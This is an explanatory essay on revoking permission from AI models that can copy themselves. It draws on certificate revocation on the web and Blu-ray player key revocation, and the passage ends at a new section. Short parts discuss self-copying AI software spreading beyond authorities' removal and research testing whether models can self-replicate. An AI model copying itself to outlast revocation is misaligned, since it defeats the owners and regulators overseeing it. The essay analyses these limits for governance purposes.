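# Can a license be revoked from AI software that can copy itself?

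## What it means to revoke permission from software

Most software runs with someone's permission. A copyright owner, employer or government allows a person or company to run a program, usually on conditions, and can often revoke that permission, which means withdrawing it before it expires. Regulators, companies and courts may also want to revoke permission from AI models, the trained programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. But a model can run on thousands of machines at once, and anyone who gets hold of its file can make another copy. Which copies stop running, if any, when an authority or owner revokes permission?

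Revoking permission sometimes stops all use of the software. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department informed the AI company Anthropic that it needed a license to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Microsoft had less success withdrawing WizardLM 2, a model its researchers had put online for anyone to download. They deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test, but 404 Media reported that several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it elsewhere.

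### Three kinds of permission

The word "license" covers permissions that work quite differently, and it is easy to argue at cross purposes about revoking one.

A private license comes from an owner, under copyright or contract. The Chinese company Moonshot AI attached one to its model Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about new models, notes that under this license, a business that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. A company that ignored this term would risk a lawsuit, but its copy of Kimi K3 would run as before.

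Even the lawsuit may have a weak legal basis. Open-source licenses are essentially copyright licenses, and copyright requires a human author, so it is doubtful that the numbers inside a trained model qualify. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) raises this doubt but notes that there is no settled precedent. An owner without copyright has to rely on contract, which generally binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who got the file from a friend may not have agreed to anything.

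A public license comes from a government body. The Administrative Procedure Act, the statute on how US federal agencies make decisions, defines "license" very broadly, to include any agency permit, certificate, approval, registration "or other form of permission", and "licensing" includes revoking and suspending one (U.S. Code, 2016). The export license that Anthropic needed is a public license. The certificates proposed in *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), which a high-risk AI system would need for as long as it operates, would also count. The certifying body could suspend a certificate after a serious incident, or when the system had changed beyond its approved scope.

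The last kind is a technical authorization, or credential, which is a key, token or certificate that a program presents to another computer to get access. A customer's program sends a key with every request to an AI company's servers, and a website presents a certificate to a visitor's browser. No judge has to act, because the other computer refuses a bad credential, but it can refuse only when somebody asks it for something.

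These permissions can end at different times. A firm can lose its public license and still hold a working key, or its key can expire while its contracts are still in order.

### Revocation, disabling and deletion

Revocation is a declaration that a permission has ended. Disabling a copy of the software makes it unable to run or act, and deleting the copy removes it from the machine. Revocation alone does neither, just as revoking a driving license leaves the person physically able to drive.

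Suspending a driver's license does not disable the car. In *Observational Study of the Extent of Driving While Suspended for Alcohol-Impaired Driving*, McCartt, Geary and Nissen (2002) studied how many people drive anyway. Professional investigators watched first-time drunk-driving offenders during their suspensions, for four hours on a weekday morning and four hours on a weekend evening. In Milwaukee, 30 of the 57 offenders (53%) drove at least once while under observation, as did 8 of 36 (22%) in Bergen County, New Jersey. Many of the others never left home. Among those who traveled, 88% drove in Milwaukee and 36% in Bergen County. The rates over a whole suspension were probably higher, since the investigators watched each person for only eight hours.

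Different penalties may explain part of the gap between the two places. New Jersey punished driving under suspension with at least ten days in jail and also withdrew the vehicle's registration, while Wisconsin had no mandatory minimum penalty. But the Milwaukee group also had much worse records: 67% had received some other suspension in the previous five years, against 17% in Bergen County. Suspension did reduce driving in New Jersey. Of the 28 Bergen County offenders who later got their licenses back, 25% drove while suspended and 54% drove after reinstatement.

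Some drivers never learn that they have lost permission to drive. Duncan, Clifford and Matsui, in *An examination of the behaviour of suspended drivers*, analyzed 4,600 driver records and found that 34% of the drivers drove while suspended, and another 23% drove but said they had been unaware of the suspension. California DMV (2020) judged that most drivers with suspended or revoked licenses keep driving, and estimated that those who do have about three times the normal crash risk.

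Disabling software is like fitting a car with a lock that keeps the engine off until the driver shows a valid license, and deleting it is like taking the car away. A company that shuts down its servers has disabled a model but still has the file, so it can start the model again later. Deleting the file is more final, but it removes only that copy.

Revoking an AI program's permission can matter a good deal in law even if it doesn't stop the program. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for a legal framework for AI programs that act on somebody's behalf, separates "legal revocation" from "technical deprovisioning", which means cutting off the program's access. Under the proposal, the terms of the revocation determine the legal status of anything the program attempts afterwards, regardless of which technical control finally stops it. For example, if the program keeps placing orders for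 an hour after the revocation, the revocation affects who has to pay for them.

### Who has to act

A working revocation usually involves three parties. The *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2024) from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, illustrates them with a university degree. The university is the issuer, the graduate is the holder, and an employer who checks the degree before hiring is the "verifier", more commonly called the relying party.

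Suppose a university withdraws a degree for fraud. It has to record the withdrawal somewhere employers will look, and an employer has to check that record and then decline to hire the graduate. An employer who only glances at the framed certificate will notice nothing wrong. The graduate could hand the certificate back, but a fraudster has little reason to. Revocation therefore depends mostly on the university and the employer, and it has an effect only if the graduate needs an employer.

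Software can often run without a relying party. A browser can fill that role between a website and its visitors, and a cloud company can fill it between a program and the computer it runs on. But an offline program on its user's own computer has no relying party unless its maker built a check into the program or the machine.

Someone must decide what happens when a license check cannot go through because the network is down or the issuer's server has crashed. A fail-open system lets the holder continue, while a fail-closed system stops the holder until the check succeeds. Browser engineers call these soft-fail and hard-fail, as the security engineer Adam Langley explained on his blog, ImperialViolet (2014). If a hospital's software fails closed, a fault in a remote server can take it away from doctors who have done nothing wrong. If it fails open, anyone able to block the message can ignore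 the revocation, which is why Langley compared soft-fail checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash (ImperialViolet, 2012).

A lease is a permission that lapses after a short time unless the issuer renews it. Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed the idea in *Leases* for networked computers that keep local copies of shared files. When a server changes a file, no machine should keep working from the old version, but the server may be unable to reach every machine that has a copy. If each machine's right to use its copy expires after a fixed time, the server can wait for that time to pass and then make the change. A lost connection then only delays the change.

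An issuer can revoke a lease by not renewing it, without having to find the holder or deliver a message. A copy that respects a one-hour lease will stop within an hour, whether or not it is connected. Shorter leases make revocation faster but increase traffic. If 100,000 running copies have ten-minute leases, they need 14.4 million renewals a day, or about 167 every second, and an outage at the issuer longer than ten minutes stops them all. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building leases into the chips that run AI models, so that refusing a renewal would work as a remote off-switch.

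All of this depends on the condition "respects the lease". Some mechanism has to track the time and stop the software when the lease runs out. If that mechanism is a few lines of code on a computer the holder controls, the holder may be able to delete them.

### Models, instances and agents

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training that turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of these numbers, and according to Willison they take up 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Copying the file over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about three and a half hours. Running a model of this size is harder than storing it, but still within reach of a determined private person. Willison expected two $10,000 desktop computers to be enough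 to run Kimi K2.5, an earlier model of 595 gigabytes.

Any license check is in the program that runs the model's weights or in the hardware that program runs on, because the weights contain no clock and no list of permitted users.

An instance is one running copy of a model. A single file of weights can supply thousands of instances, and stopping all of them leaves the file intact. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that plans towards goals and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files, acting on the web or delegating work to other agents. To do this, an agent often has its own accounts and credentials for software tools, which the issuer can also revoke. If a company revokes an agent's password to its payment system, the agent can no longer use that password to make payments,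 even if the underlying model keeps running.

Revocation depends largely on whether the weights ever leave the developer. The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers and customers use the model over the internet, so the provider can watch how they use it, cut off an account, or shut the whole model down. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe such a release as a one-way step, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Some of them work at Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models itself, so this point does not come only from rivals of open-weight developers.

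Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but add that websites such as Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, can take a model down, which is a real obstacle for casual users. Motivated users can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere.

A model can also be both open-weight and hosted. When Willison wrote about Kimi K3 on the day of its release, seven providers were already selling access to it. A revocation by Moonshot would have had to take effect at each of those companies and with everyone who had downloaded the file for private use.

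### What copying changes

A permission normally names its holder, such as a company, a user or a machine, but a copy of a model's weights doesn't include that name. If a departing employee takes a licensed company's model home, the files at home and at the office are the same sequence of numbers, and nobody can tell by inspecting them which one has permission to run. Developers can plant a fingerprint in a model so that altered versions can still be traced to the original. Tse and colleagues caution that such marks are harder to sustain once the weights are public. A mark shared by every copy also identifies only the model, not the holder. A developer could mark each customer's file differently, but all copies of a given customer's file would still be identical.

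So the permission has to attach to something outside the weights, such as an account, a particular machine or a key. A key stored on the same disk as the weights doesn't help, because a thief can copy both.

Revocation is also difficult because notices and software updates travel over a network and cannot reach a copy on a disconnected computer. Connected copies depend on their operators to install updates, and Bengio and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will do so. There are a great many operators. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025, covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. The download count is a poor guide to how many copies exist today, because people delete some copies and pass others on, and nobody keeps a register of them.

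In all these cases a person chose to make the copy, by downloading a file or carrying it out of the building, and a court that finds this person can order the copy deleted. Software that copies itself writes its own files to a second machine and starts them there, with no human action needed after the first launch. The second machine's owner may not know the software is there. Malicious programs have long spread this way, some of them to build botnets, which are networks of infected computers run by whoever controls the infecting software. More recently, researchers have tested whether AI models can also copy themselves.

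Self-copying software can also multiply faster than the authorities remove it. Suppose each copy makes one new copy a day, and the authorities remove 40% of all copies each evening. A hundred copies become 200, the authorities remove 80, and 120 are left, more than the day before. The authorities would have to remove over half of the copies every day to make the number fall. New copies of software that can't copy itself can also appear after a revocation, but each needs a person willing to make it.

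### Four older records

Engineers, companies and courts tried to revoke permission from software and devices long before anyone worried about AI models, and four of these efforts are directly relevant to this question.

Web certificates have the clearest division of roles: certificate companies issue them, websites hold them and browsers rely on them. They show what relying parties do in practice when a revocation check is slow or gets no answer. Copy protection for films tests revocation against a holder who owns the device, has the secret keys inside it and can take it apart at leisure.

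Vendors of commercial software have remotely shut off paying customers. Customers have sued, and the judgments bear on how far a license issuer may go against a business that depends on the program. For software that copies itself, the closest comparison is a botnet takedown, although the infecting programs never had permission to run. The people trying to stop them had to deal with many computers whose owners mostly did not know they were infected.

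## Web certificates: revocations that browsers did not check

When a browser opens an address that begins with "https", the website has to prove that it is the site named in the address. It does this with a TLS certificate, a small file named after Transport Layer Security, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A certificate authority, such as DigiCert or Let's Encrypt, issues and digitally signs the certificate, which ties a domain name, such as example.com, to a public key. The website keeps a matching private key secret. The browser checks the signature against its list of trusted authorities, then makes the website prove that it has the private key.

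By signing a certificate, the issuer attests only that it followed its published procedures and that the applicant met its criteria, according to *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), an article on the blog of APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. For most certificates the only criterion is control of the domain name, so a scammer who registers a misleading name can get a valid certificate for it.

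A website's certificate is public and is useless to a thief without the matching private key. A thief who copies the key can impersonate the website, and the owner may not notice because the original key stays on the server. The owner can have the issuer revoke the certificate by adding its serial number to a list. Revocation doesn't change the certificate itself, so a browser can learn of it only from the issuer's records or a copy of them.

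Revocation therefore requires the owner to request it, the issuer to publish it and the browser to check for it. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) observed in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* that website administrators argued revoking was pointless because browsers rarely checked, and browser makers argued checking was pointless because administrators rarely revoked. When a hosting company obtains and manages the certificate, the customer doesn't have the private key and generally cannot revoke the certificate directly, according to *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025).

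### Lists and live queries

The oldest way to publish revocations is the certificate revocation list, or CRL. Each issuer regularly publishes a signed list of the serial numbers of certificates it has revoked, with the date by which the next list will appear. The browser downloads the list, checks the signature and the date, and looks for the serial number of the website's certificate. One of Let's Encrypt's lists had 1,562 entries in April 2026, and a browser checking a single website would have to download them all. Liu and colleagues found that the median certificate pointed to a list of 51 kilobytes, and that one of Apple's lists was 76 megabytes. Downloading a list before opening a page would have delayed the page, so browsers mostly skipped the download.

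The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaced the list with a query about a single certificate. The browser sends the certificate's serial number to the issuer's server, which returns a signed response of good, revoked or unknown. The exchange is usually under a kilobyte, but the page has to wait for it, and the issuer learns which websites each visitor opens. The issuer also has to run servers that can handle the volume of queries, which for Let's Encrypt was about 340 billion a month at the start of 2025. The response may still be days old, because issuers prepare responses in advance and browsers may cache them. One response that APNIC retrieved was valid for a week.

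If no answer came, most browsers failed open, meaning they accepted the certificate. This makes the check nearly useless in the case that matters most. Suppose a thief has copied a bank's private key, and the bank has had the certificate revoked. To use the key, the thief has to get between a customer and the bank, for example by running the wireless network in a café. When the customer types the bank's address, the thief's computer answers with the revoked certificate and proves that it has the key. The customer's browser then sends a query to the issuer, but the query has to cross the thief's network, and the thief blocks it. After a short wait, the browser accepts the certificate and opens the page.

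A stolen key is of little use to someone who cannot intercept the victim's traffic, and someone who can intercept it can usually block the revocation query too. Langley's complaint was that the check therefore works mainly when nobody is attacking. Mutton (2014), in *Certificate revocation*, accepts the argument but notes that fail-open checks can still help against a certificate for a deceptive name such as paypol.com. The person behind that site usually cannot block the query because they do not control the visitor's network.

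Browser makers had reasons for not failing closed. Mutton gives the example of hotel wireless networks, where a guest must first open a secure payment page. The browser can't reach the issuer until the guest has paid, so a browser that failed closed would block the payment page. Browser makers also expected users to blame the browser whenever an issuer's server went down. Liu and colleagues thought browsers should fail closed anyway, since users would learn of the risk and customers would put pressure on unreliable issuers. No browser maker wanted to go first, because a page that failed in its browser would open in a competitor's.

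### Stapled responses

With OCSP stapling, the website fetches the issuer's signed response on whether its certificate has been revoked, and sends that response to each visitor with the certificate. The browser doesn't need to contact the issuer, so the issuer no longer learns who visits the site. One response serves thousands of visitors.

Stapling gives an honest website speed and privacy, but an impostor can leave the answer out. A browser that treats a missing staple like an unanswered query will still accept the certificate. Issuers could close this gap with "must-staple", a mark in the certificate that makes a browser refuse it unless a current answer is attached. The certificate then works like a lease, because it stops working within days if the issuer stops signing answers that say it has not been revoked. Even then, an impostor could save an answer from just before the revocation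 and keep presenting it until it expired, which could take up to ten days under the industry's rules.

*Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (Korzhitskii and Carlsson, 2021) described must-staple as not yet widely adopted. Website administrators had to switch stapling on themselves, and a mistake under must-staple would take their own site offline. Liu and colleagues found that in March 2015, only about 3% of certificates were hosted solely on servers that supported even ordinary stapling.

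### Lists that arrive in advance

The oldest method, checking a list of revoked certificates, survived with a change in who delivers the list. Chrome stopped making OCSP queries for ordinary certificates in 2012. Google instead collects the issuers' lists, selects some of the entries and sends the selection, called a CRLSet, to every copy of Chrome. The browser then looks up each certificate on the user's machine, so a thief who controls the café's network has no query to block. The thief can block the next update, but Chrome still applies the revocations it received before the customer connected.

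CRLSets cover few revocations. Google capped the file at 250 kilobytes, and Liu and colleagues found only 41,105 of 11.5 million revocations in it, or 0.35%. Coverage was higher for the thousand most visited domains, but still only 41 of their 392 revoked certificates ever appeared. When APNIC retrieved the list some years later, it had 1,081 entries, fewer than the single Let's Encrypt list mentioned above. Google means to include the most important revocations, and a short list may well contain those. But this lets a company that is neither the issuer nor the holder of a certificate decide whether its revocation is included.

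Mozilla wanted to send every revocation to its browser, Firefox. Its system, CRLite, packs the revocations into Bloom filters, a compact way of recording which items belong to a set. A Bloom filter never misses a revoked certificate but sometimes flags a good one by mistake. Issuers record their certificates in public logs, so Mozilla can work out in advance which good certificates the filter would wrongly flag and add more filters to correct the errors. APNIC reports that CRLite reduced 6.7 gigabytes of certificate serial numbers to a 1.3-megabyte filter. A more compact successor, built on a structure called a Clubcard, reached desktop users with Firefox 137 in April 2025. That August, Firefox stopped sending OCSP queries for ordinary certificates.

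Compressed lists may spread beyond browsers. *Atlas* (2026) proposes them for internet-connected devices such as sensors. Each manufacturer would publish a filter of its revoked devices, and the gateways that devices connect to would check it locally and drop connections from revoked devices.

A browser maker can also block a certificate itself, without going through the issuer. In 2011 an attacker obtained fraudulent certificates from the issuer Comodo, including one for Firefox's add-ons website. Comodo revoked them, but Mozilla didn't rely on the revocation and released new versions of Firefox that blocked some of the certificates by name.

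### Heartbleed and the 2015 measurements

Two studies from this period measured how often people revoked certificates and how often browsers detected the revocations. Their findings about browsers are out of date, but the studies remain the best evidence of what happens when revocation depends on everyone involved doing their part.

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, software that many web servers use for encryption. After it became public on April 7, 2014, anyone could send a malformed message to a vulnerable server and receive up to 64 kilobytes of its memory, possibly including the private key. The server kept no record of this, so owners of vulnerable sites had to assume their keys had been stolen. After repairing the software, they needed to get a new key and certificate and have the old certificate revoked.

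*Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, by Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, tracked the certificates of the million most popular domains. Three weeks after Heartbleed was announced, owners had not replaced over 73% of the vulnerable certificates and had not revoked over 87%. Even among owners who did get a new certificate, 60% left the old one unrevoked. Issuers did not cause the delay, since they had updated over 95% of their revocation lists within the previous day. The delay came from people, as revocations fell sharply at weekends, even right after the announcement.

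Some of those who replaced their certificates kept the same private key, so a thief who had that key could use the new certificate too. Netcraft reported in *keys left unchanged in many heartbleed replacement certificates* that only 14% of affected websites had replaced their certificate, changed the key and revoked the old certificate.

The 2015 study by Liu and colleagues used 74 scans of the whole IPv4 internet, made between October 2013 and March 2015. Of the 38.5 million certificates in the scans, browsers would have accepted 5.1 million at some point. From October 2014, the team downloaded 2,800 revocation lists every day to see which of these 5.1 million had been revoked. Issuers had revoked over 8% of those that had not expired, mostly because of Heartbleed. Before Heartbleed, the share was a little over 1%.

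Most of the revoked 8% were no longer in use, because their owners had replaced them. Of the certificates that websites were still presenting, under 1% had been revoked. The danger came from the replaced certificates, because a thief with the right key could still present one to a browser that didn't check for revocation.

The researchers tested whether 30 combinations of browser and operating system checked for revoked certificates. They created their own certificate authority, installed it as trusted on the test machines and set up 244 test cases. Some cases used a revoked certificate, and in others the issuer's server could not be found or did not respond. No browser passed every test in its default settings. Internet Explorer did best, and version 11 rejected a website's certificate when it could not find out whether the certificate had been revoked. Firefox ignored revocation lists.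 Chrome made full checks only for "extended validation" certificates, whose owners the issuer had investigated more thoroughly.

Liu and colleagues tested mobile browsers on iPhones, Android and Windows phones, and none checked whether certificates had been revoked. The Android browsers did ask websites for a stapled answer, but they opened the page even when the answer was "revoked". Liu and colleagues attribute the lack of checking to a wish to save bandwidth, though that can't explain ignoring an answer that had already arrived.

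### Certificates that expire sooner

Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, switched off its OCSP service on August 6, 2025. It now publishes lists of revoked certificates instead, which browser makers can collect and compress. At the same time, the industry began making certificates expire sooner so that it would depend less on revocation.

The rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, where issuers and browser makers agree on what they call the Baseline Requirements. In April 2025 the members voted to shorten the longest permitted life of a certificate in stages:

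| Certificates issued from | Longest permitted life |
|---|---|
| before March 15, 2026 | 398 days |
| March 15, 2026 | 200 days |
| March 15, 2027 | 100 days |
| March 15, 2029 | 47 days |

Let's Encrypt is ahead of this timetable. Its standard certificates last 90 days, and it plans to cut them to 64 days in February 2027 and to 45 days a year later. Since January 2026 it has also offered every customer a certificate that lasts about six days. The Baseline Requirements do not require issuers to revoke certificates with such short lifetimes, because they would expire before news of a revocation reached browsers.

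APNIC doubts that 45-day certificates will do much for security, because attackers now break in, deceive people and steal data within hours. A stolen key that works for 45 days is about as useful to them as one that works for 90. APNIC calls the whole arrangement "same-week service in a nanosecond world". The objection is fair for 45-day certificates but weaker for six-day ones.

DigiCert made a better argument for the shorter lifetimes after the episode described below. An organization that has to replace its certificates every six weeks will stop doing it by hand. Once a program replaces them, an urgent revocation is much less likely to take a website offline.

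### How long a stolen key stays usable

The effect of these choices is easiest to see by adding up the delays after a theft:

usable time = detection + decision + publication + the shorter of cache life and remaining certificate life

Detection is the time until somebody notices the theft. Decision is the time until the owner or issuer decides to revoke, and publication is the time until the revocation is on the list. Cache life is how long a browser keeps trusting an older copy of the list. The certificate's remaining life is measured from publication. If the certificate expires before publication, the count stops at expiry. The same sum applies to other credentials, including the short-lived ones that some AI agents use.

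Suppose a thief copies the private key on the day the certificate is issued. The owner notices after three days and takes a day to decide to revoke the certificate, and the issuer takes another day to publish the revocation. No browser could detect the revocation until five days after the theft.

The Let's Encrypt revocation list from April 2026 was valid for nine days. If a certificate is revoked five days after it is issued, a browser that fetched such a list just before the revocation may trust the certificate for nine more days, or 14 in all. A browser that never checks will accept a 90-day certificate for its remaining 85 days. A six-day certificate expires one day after the revocation, whether or not the browser checks.

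| | Theft noticed after 3 days | Theft noticed after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day certificate, list cached for nine days | 14 days | 41 days |
| 90-day certificate, browser never checks | 90 days | 90 days |
| Six-day certificate, new key at each renewal | 6 days | 6 days |
| Six-day certificate, same key at each renewal | up to 10 days | up to 37 days |

The last row shows a weakness of short-lived certificates. If the website renews automatically and keeps its old key, the thief can use each new certificate too, because the website sends it to every visitor. This continues until somebody notices the theft and stops the renewals for that key, and then for up to six more days until the last certificate expires. Langley, who proposed replacing revocation with certificates that last a few days, considered it an advantage that the key would not have to change each time. Keeping the key makes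 renewal simpler, but changing it at every renewal stops even a thief the website never noticed, provided the thief no longer has access to the server.

The nine-day delay is the worst case for a cached list. In Liu and colleagues' data, 60% of the revocations that reached Chrome's CRLSets appeared there within a day and over 90% within two days, not counting the time to reach each browser. No method of publishing revocations shortens the time to detection, which is by far the largest delay in the right-hand column.

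### DigiCert's five days

Deciding to revoke can also take longer than the technical work. In July 2024 DigiCert found that it had to revoke 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers. In *DigiCert*, the company's incident report on Mozilla's public bug tracker, Rowley traced the problem to a missing underscore.

Before issuing a certificate, DigiCert must confirm that the applicant controls the domain. One way is to give the applicant a random string to publish in the domain's records in DNS, the internet's address directory. In one variant, the string must begin with an underscore, which a system DigiCert had been building since 2019 sometimes left out.

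DigiCert told customers that the risk was "practically negligible", since a random string was very unlikely to match a real name by chance. A participant on the bug tracker replied that this missed the purpose of the underscore. Some services let anyone create a name under the service's own domain, but reserve names that begin with an underscore. Without the underscore, a user of such a service could have created the name DigiCert asked for and obtained a certificate for somebody else's domain.

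The Baseline Requirements give an issuer 24 hours to revoke a certificate when the issuer's domain check has failed, and DigiCert said in its notice that the rule applied "without exception". The company emailed its customers at 22:36 UTC on July 29. Rowley (2024) describes what happened next in *DigiCert*, a second report about the delay that followed.

The next morning Alegeus Technologies, a DigiCert customer whose websites give people access to healthcare accounts, asked a federal court in Utah for a temporary restraining order. A judge can grant this short emergency order without hearing the other side. The judge granted it about an hour after Alegeus filed, before DigiCert could respond, and barred DigiCert from revoking the certificates of 72 Alegeus websites for seven days or until a hearing.

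CA/B Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a presentation to the industry's rule-making body, summarizes Alegeus's arguments. Alegeus said that millions of people would lose access to their healthcare accounts and that it would face penalties and lawsuits. It also said that DigiCert had caused the problem itself, had a contract to supply valid certificates, and would suffer no harm from waiting a week. The presentation answers that the rules require customers to accept immediate revocation in such cases, and that the court did not have all the contract documents. The visitors whom revocation protects from impostors were not a party to the case, and the judge heard nothing about them.

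The court order covered fewer than one in a thousand of the affected certificates, and DigiCert could have revoked the rest on time. It had been refusing every request for a delay. But after speaking to browser makers about the effects on critical infrastructure, it concluded that some customers had exceptional circumstances. It postponed the deadline about an hour after the order. Google's Chrome team later said that it had no authority to grant exceptions and had not demanded any particular course of action.

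As word spread, DigiCert received about 500 requests for a delay. Its staff could not sort the exceptional cases from the ordinary ones while also helping customers replace their certificates, so they gave every customer who had not already finished until August 3. DigiCert completed the revocations that evening, almost five days after its email. By then it had settled with Alegeus, and the court lifted the order the same day at their joint request.

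The customers' reasons were mostly mundane, and the most common was a lack of time. Some had not seen the email, and others thought it was fraudulent. Operators of telecommunications networks, cloud services and healthcare systems warned that critical services would be interrupted. Most customers still replaced certificates by hand or needed approval first, and even some with automatic systems could not replace them within a day. DigiCert did not examine the requests closely before the new deadline, and it doubted that many described exceptional circumstances. Customers gave these reasons to get more time, so they are weak evidence of what would have broken without it.

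One participant on the bug tracker argued that DigiCert should have revoked all the affected certificates first and told customers afterwards, which would have left no time for lobbying or lawsuits. It would also have taken down an unknown number of healthcare and telephone systems without warning. A competitor proposed contracts that treat going to court as a breach, and DigiCert's lawyers replied that no court would enforce such a term. The CA/B Forum presentation suggested that issuers be required to contest court orders that block revocation, and that the industry prepare a standard response explaining why revocation matters. DigiCert decided to stop recognizing exceptional circumstances, because any hint of an exception brings a large number of requests.

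### When the issuer backs down, and when browsers drop the issuer

Let's Encrypt had faced a similar choice in 2020, with far more certificates. Domain owners can publish a record of which issuers may serve them, and a bug had kept Let's Encrypt from rechecking that record properly. It announced that it would revoke over 3 million certificates. Korzhitskii and Carlsson report that it revoked 1.7 million, mostly ones that websites had already replaced. Revoking the rest would have made browsers warn visitors away from working websites. Korzhitskii and Carlsson found that 297,000 certificates on the original list expired in March 2020 without being revoked.

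The certificates that Let's Encrypt decided not to revoke had all expired by early summer too, because its certificates lasted only 90 days. Abandoning the plan to revoke them would have mattered much more if they had lasted two years, as some issuers' certificates did then.

Browser makers decide which issuers their browsers trust, and they can stop trusting one that keeps missing revocation deadlines. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established issuer, citing repeated compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Entrust had left thousands of faulty certificates in service past the deadline for revoking them. Mozilla followed, and in 2025 Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo.

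Google could enforce this without the cooperation of Entrust or its customers, because the list of trusted issuers is part of Chrome. Even so, Chrome rejected only Entrust certificates issued after a cutoff date in November 2024, and websites could keep using older ones until they expired.

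## Copy protection for films: revoking a player after its keys leak

Film studios selling high-definition discs wanted every disc to play on millions of licensed players, but not on a player whose secret keys had leaked. Unlike a browser, a disc player may never have a network connection over which it could learn of a revocation, so it has to work with only the disc and the keys it received at the factory.

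Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that enforces limits of this kind on films, music and games. The studio encrypts the film with a disc key, then encrypts that key and stores it in a header on the disc. A player must decrypt the header before it can decrypt the film. The designers had to decide which keys should decrypt the header.

If all players shared one key, a single leak would let people decrypt every disc, and revoking the key would stop every player. Giving each player its own key and its own entry in the disc's header would allow one player to be revoked by leaving out its entry, but the header would be too large. The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), used on Blu-ray discs, has room for about two billion player numbers. At 16 bytes each, the entries would fill 34 gigabytes, more than a single-layer Blu-ray disc holds.

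### A tree of eight players

Broadcast encryption sends everybody the same message but lets only a chosen group read it. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) presents two methods for devices that cannot update their keys. Both group the devices into pairs, the pairs into fours, the fours into eights, and so on.

The simpler method has one key for every group in the tree. Eight players need 15 keys: one for each player, four for the pairs, two for the groups of four and one for all eight. Each player holds the keys of the groups it belongs to, so player 3 has its own key and the keys for groups 3–4, 1–4 and 1–8.

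At first, the disc maker encrypts the disc key once, with key 1–8. Suppose player 3's keys then leak. The disc maker can't use any of that player's four keys on new discs, but three other keys cover the remaining players, so the header now has three entries.

| Player | Keys it holds | Key that opens new discs after player 3 is revoked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1–2, 1–4, 1–8 | 1–2 |
| 2 | 2, 1–2, 1–4, 1–8 | 1–2 |
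| 3 | 3, 3–4, 1–4, 1–8 | none |
| 4 | 4, 3–4, 1–4, 1–8 | 4 |
| 5 | 5, 5–6, 5–8, 1–8 | 5–8 |
| 6 | 6, 5–6, 5–8, 1–8 | 5–8 |
| 7 | 7, 7–8, 5–8, 1–8 | 5–8 |
| 8 | 8, 7–8, 5–8, 1–8 | 5–8 |

### Fewer entries, more keys

AACS uses the other method, called subset difference, in which a group consists of all players under one point of the tree except those under a lower point. "All players except 3" is one such group, so revoking player 3 takes a single entry. If player 6's keys also leak, two entries are enough, one for "1–4 except 3" and one for "5–8 except 6".

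Each player now belongs to too many groups to store a key for each, so it computes most of its keys when it needs them. The licensing body starts with a random number, called a label, at the top of the tree. A calculation turns each label into a label for the left branch, a label for the right branch and a key. Nobody can run the calculation backwards, so a player with a label can work out the labels and keys below it but none above it.

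The label at player 3's position produces the key for "everyone except 3", so every player except player 3 must be able to get that label. Player 4 receives it directly. Players 1 and 2 receive the label for 3–4 and calculate one step down, while players 5 to 8 receive the label for 1–4 and calculate two steps down. Player 3 receives only the labels for 5–8, 1–2 and 4, and it can't calculate its own label from any of these.

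Each smaller tree inside the big one has its own labels. Player 3 needs two labels for the tree 1–4 and one for the tree 3–4, plus a key for discs that exclude nobody. With the three labels above, that makes seven items.

With N players, r of them revoked, and logarithms to base 2, the costs are:

| | Simple tree | Subset difference |
|---|---|---|
| Header entries, at most | r log(N/r) | 2r − 1 |
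| Keys stored in each player | log N + 1 | ½ log²N + ½ log N + 1 |
| 8 players, 1 revoked | 3 entries, 4 keys | 1 entry, 7 keys |
| 2 billion players, 10,000 revoked | up to about 177,000 entries, 32 keys | up to 19,999 entries, 497 keys |

The extra keys take only a few kilobytes in each player. The header is usually shorter than the maximum. *Advanced Access Content System* (2019), the specification from the system's licensing body, AACS LA, gives an average of 1.28 entries per revocation. Naor and colleagues estimated that a three-megabyte header could revoke about 250,000 devices, compared with 10,000 under the scheme that DVD Audio discs used at the time. Part of that gain came from using a few entries to revoke whole blocks of devices, such as one manufacturer's products.

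This kind of revocation is much stronger than the kind used in browsers, which could open a page with a revoked certificate by skipping the check. A revoked player cannot play a new disc even if its owner rewrites its software, because it has no key that opens the header. Pooling the keys of several revoked players doesn't help either.

### The leaks of 2007

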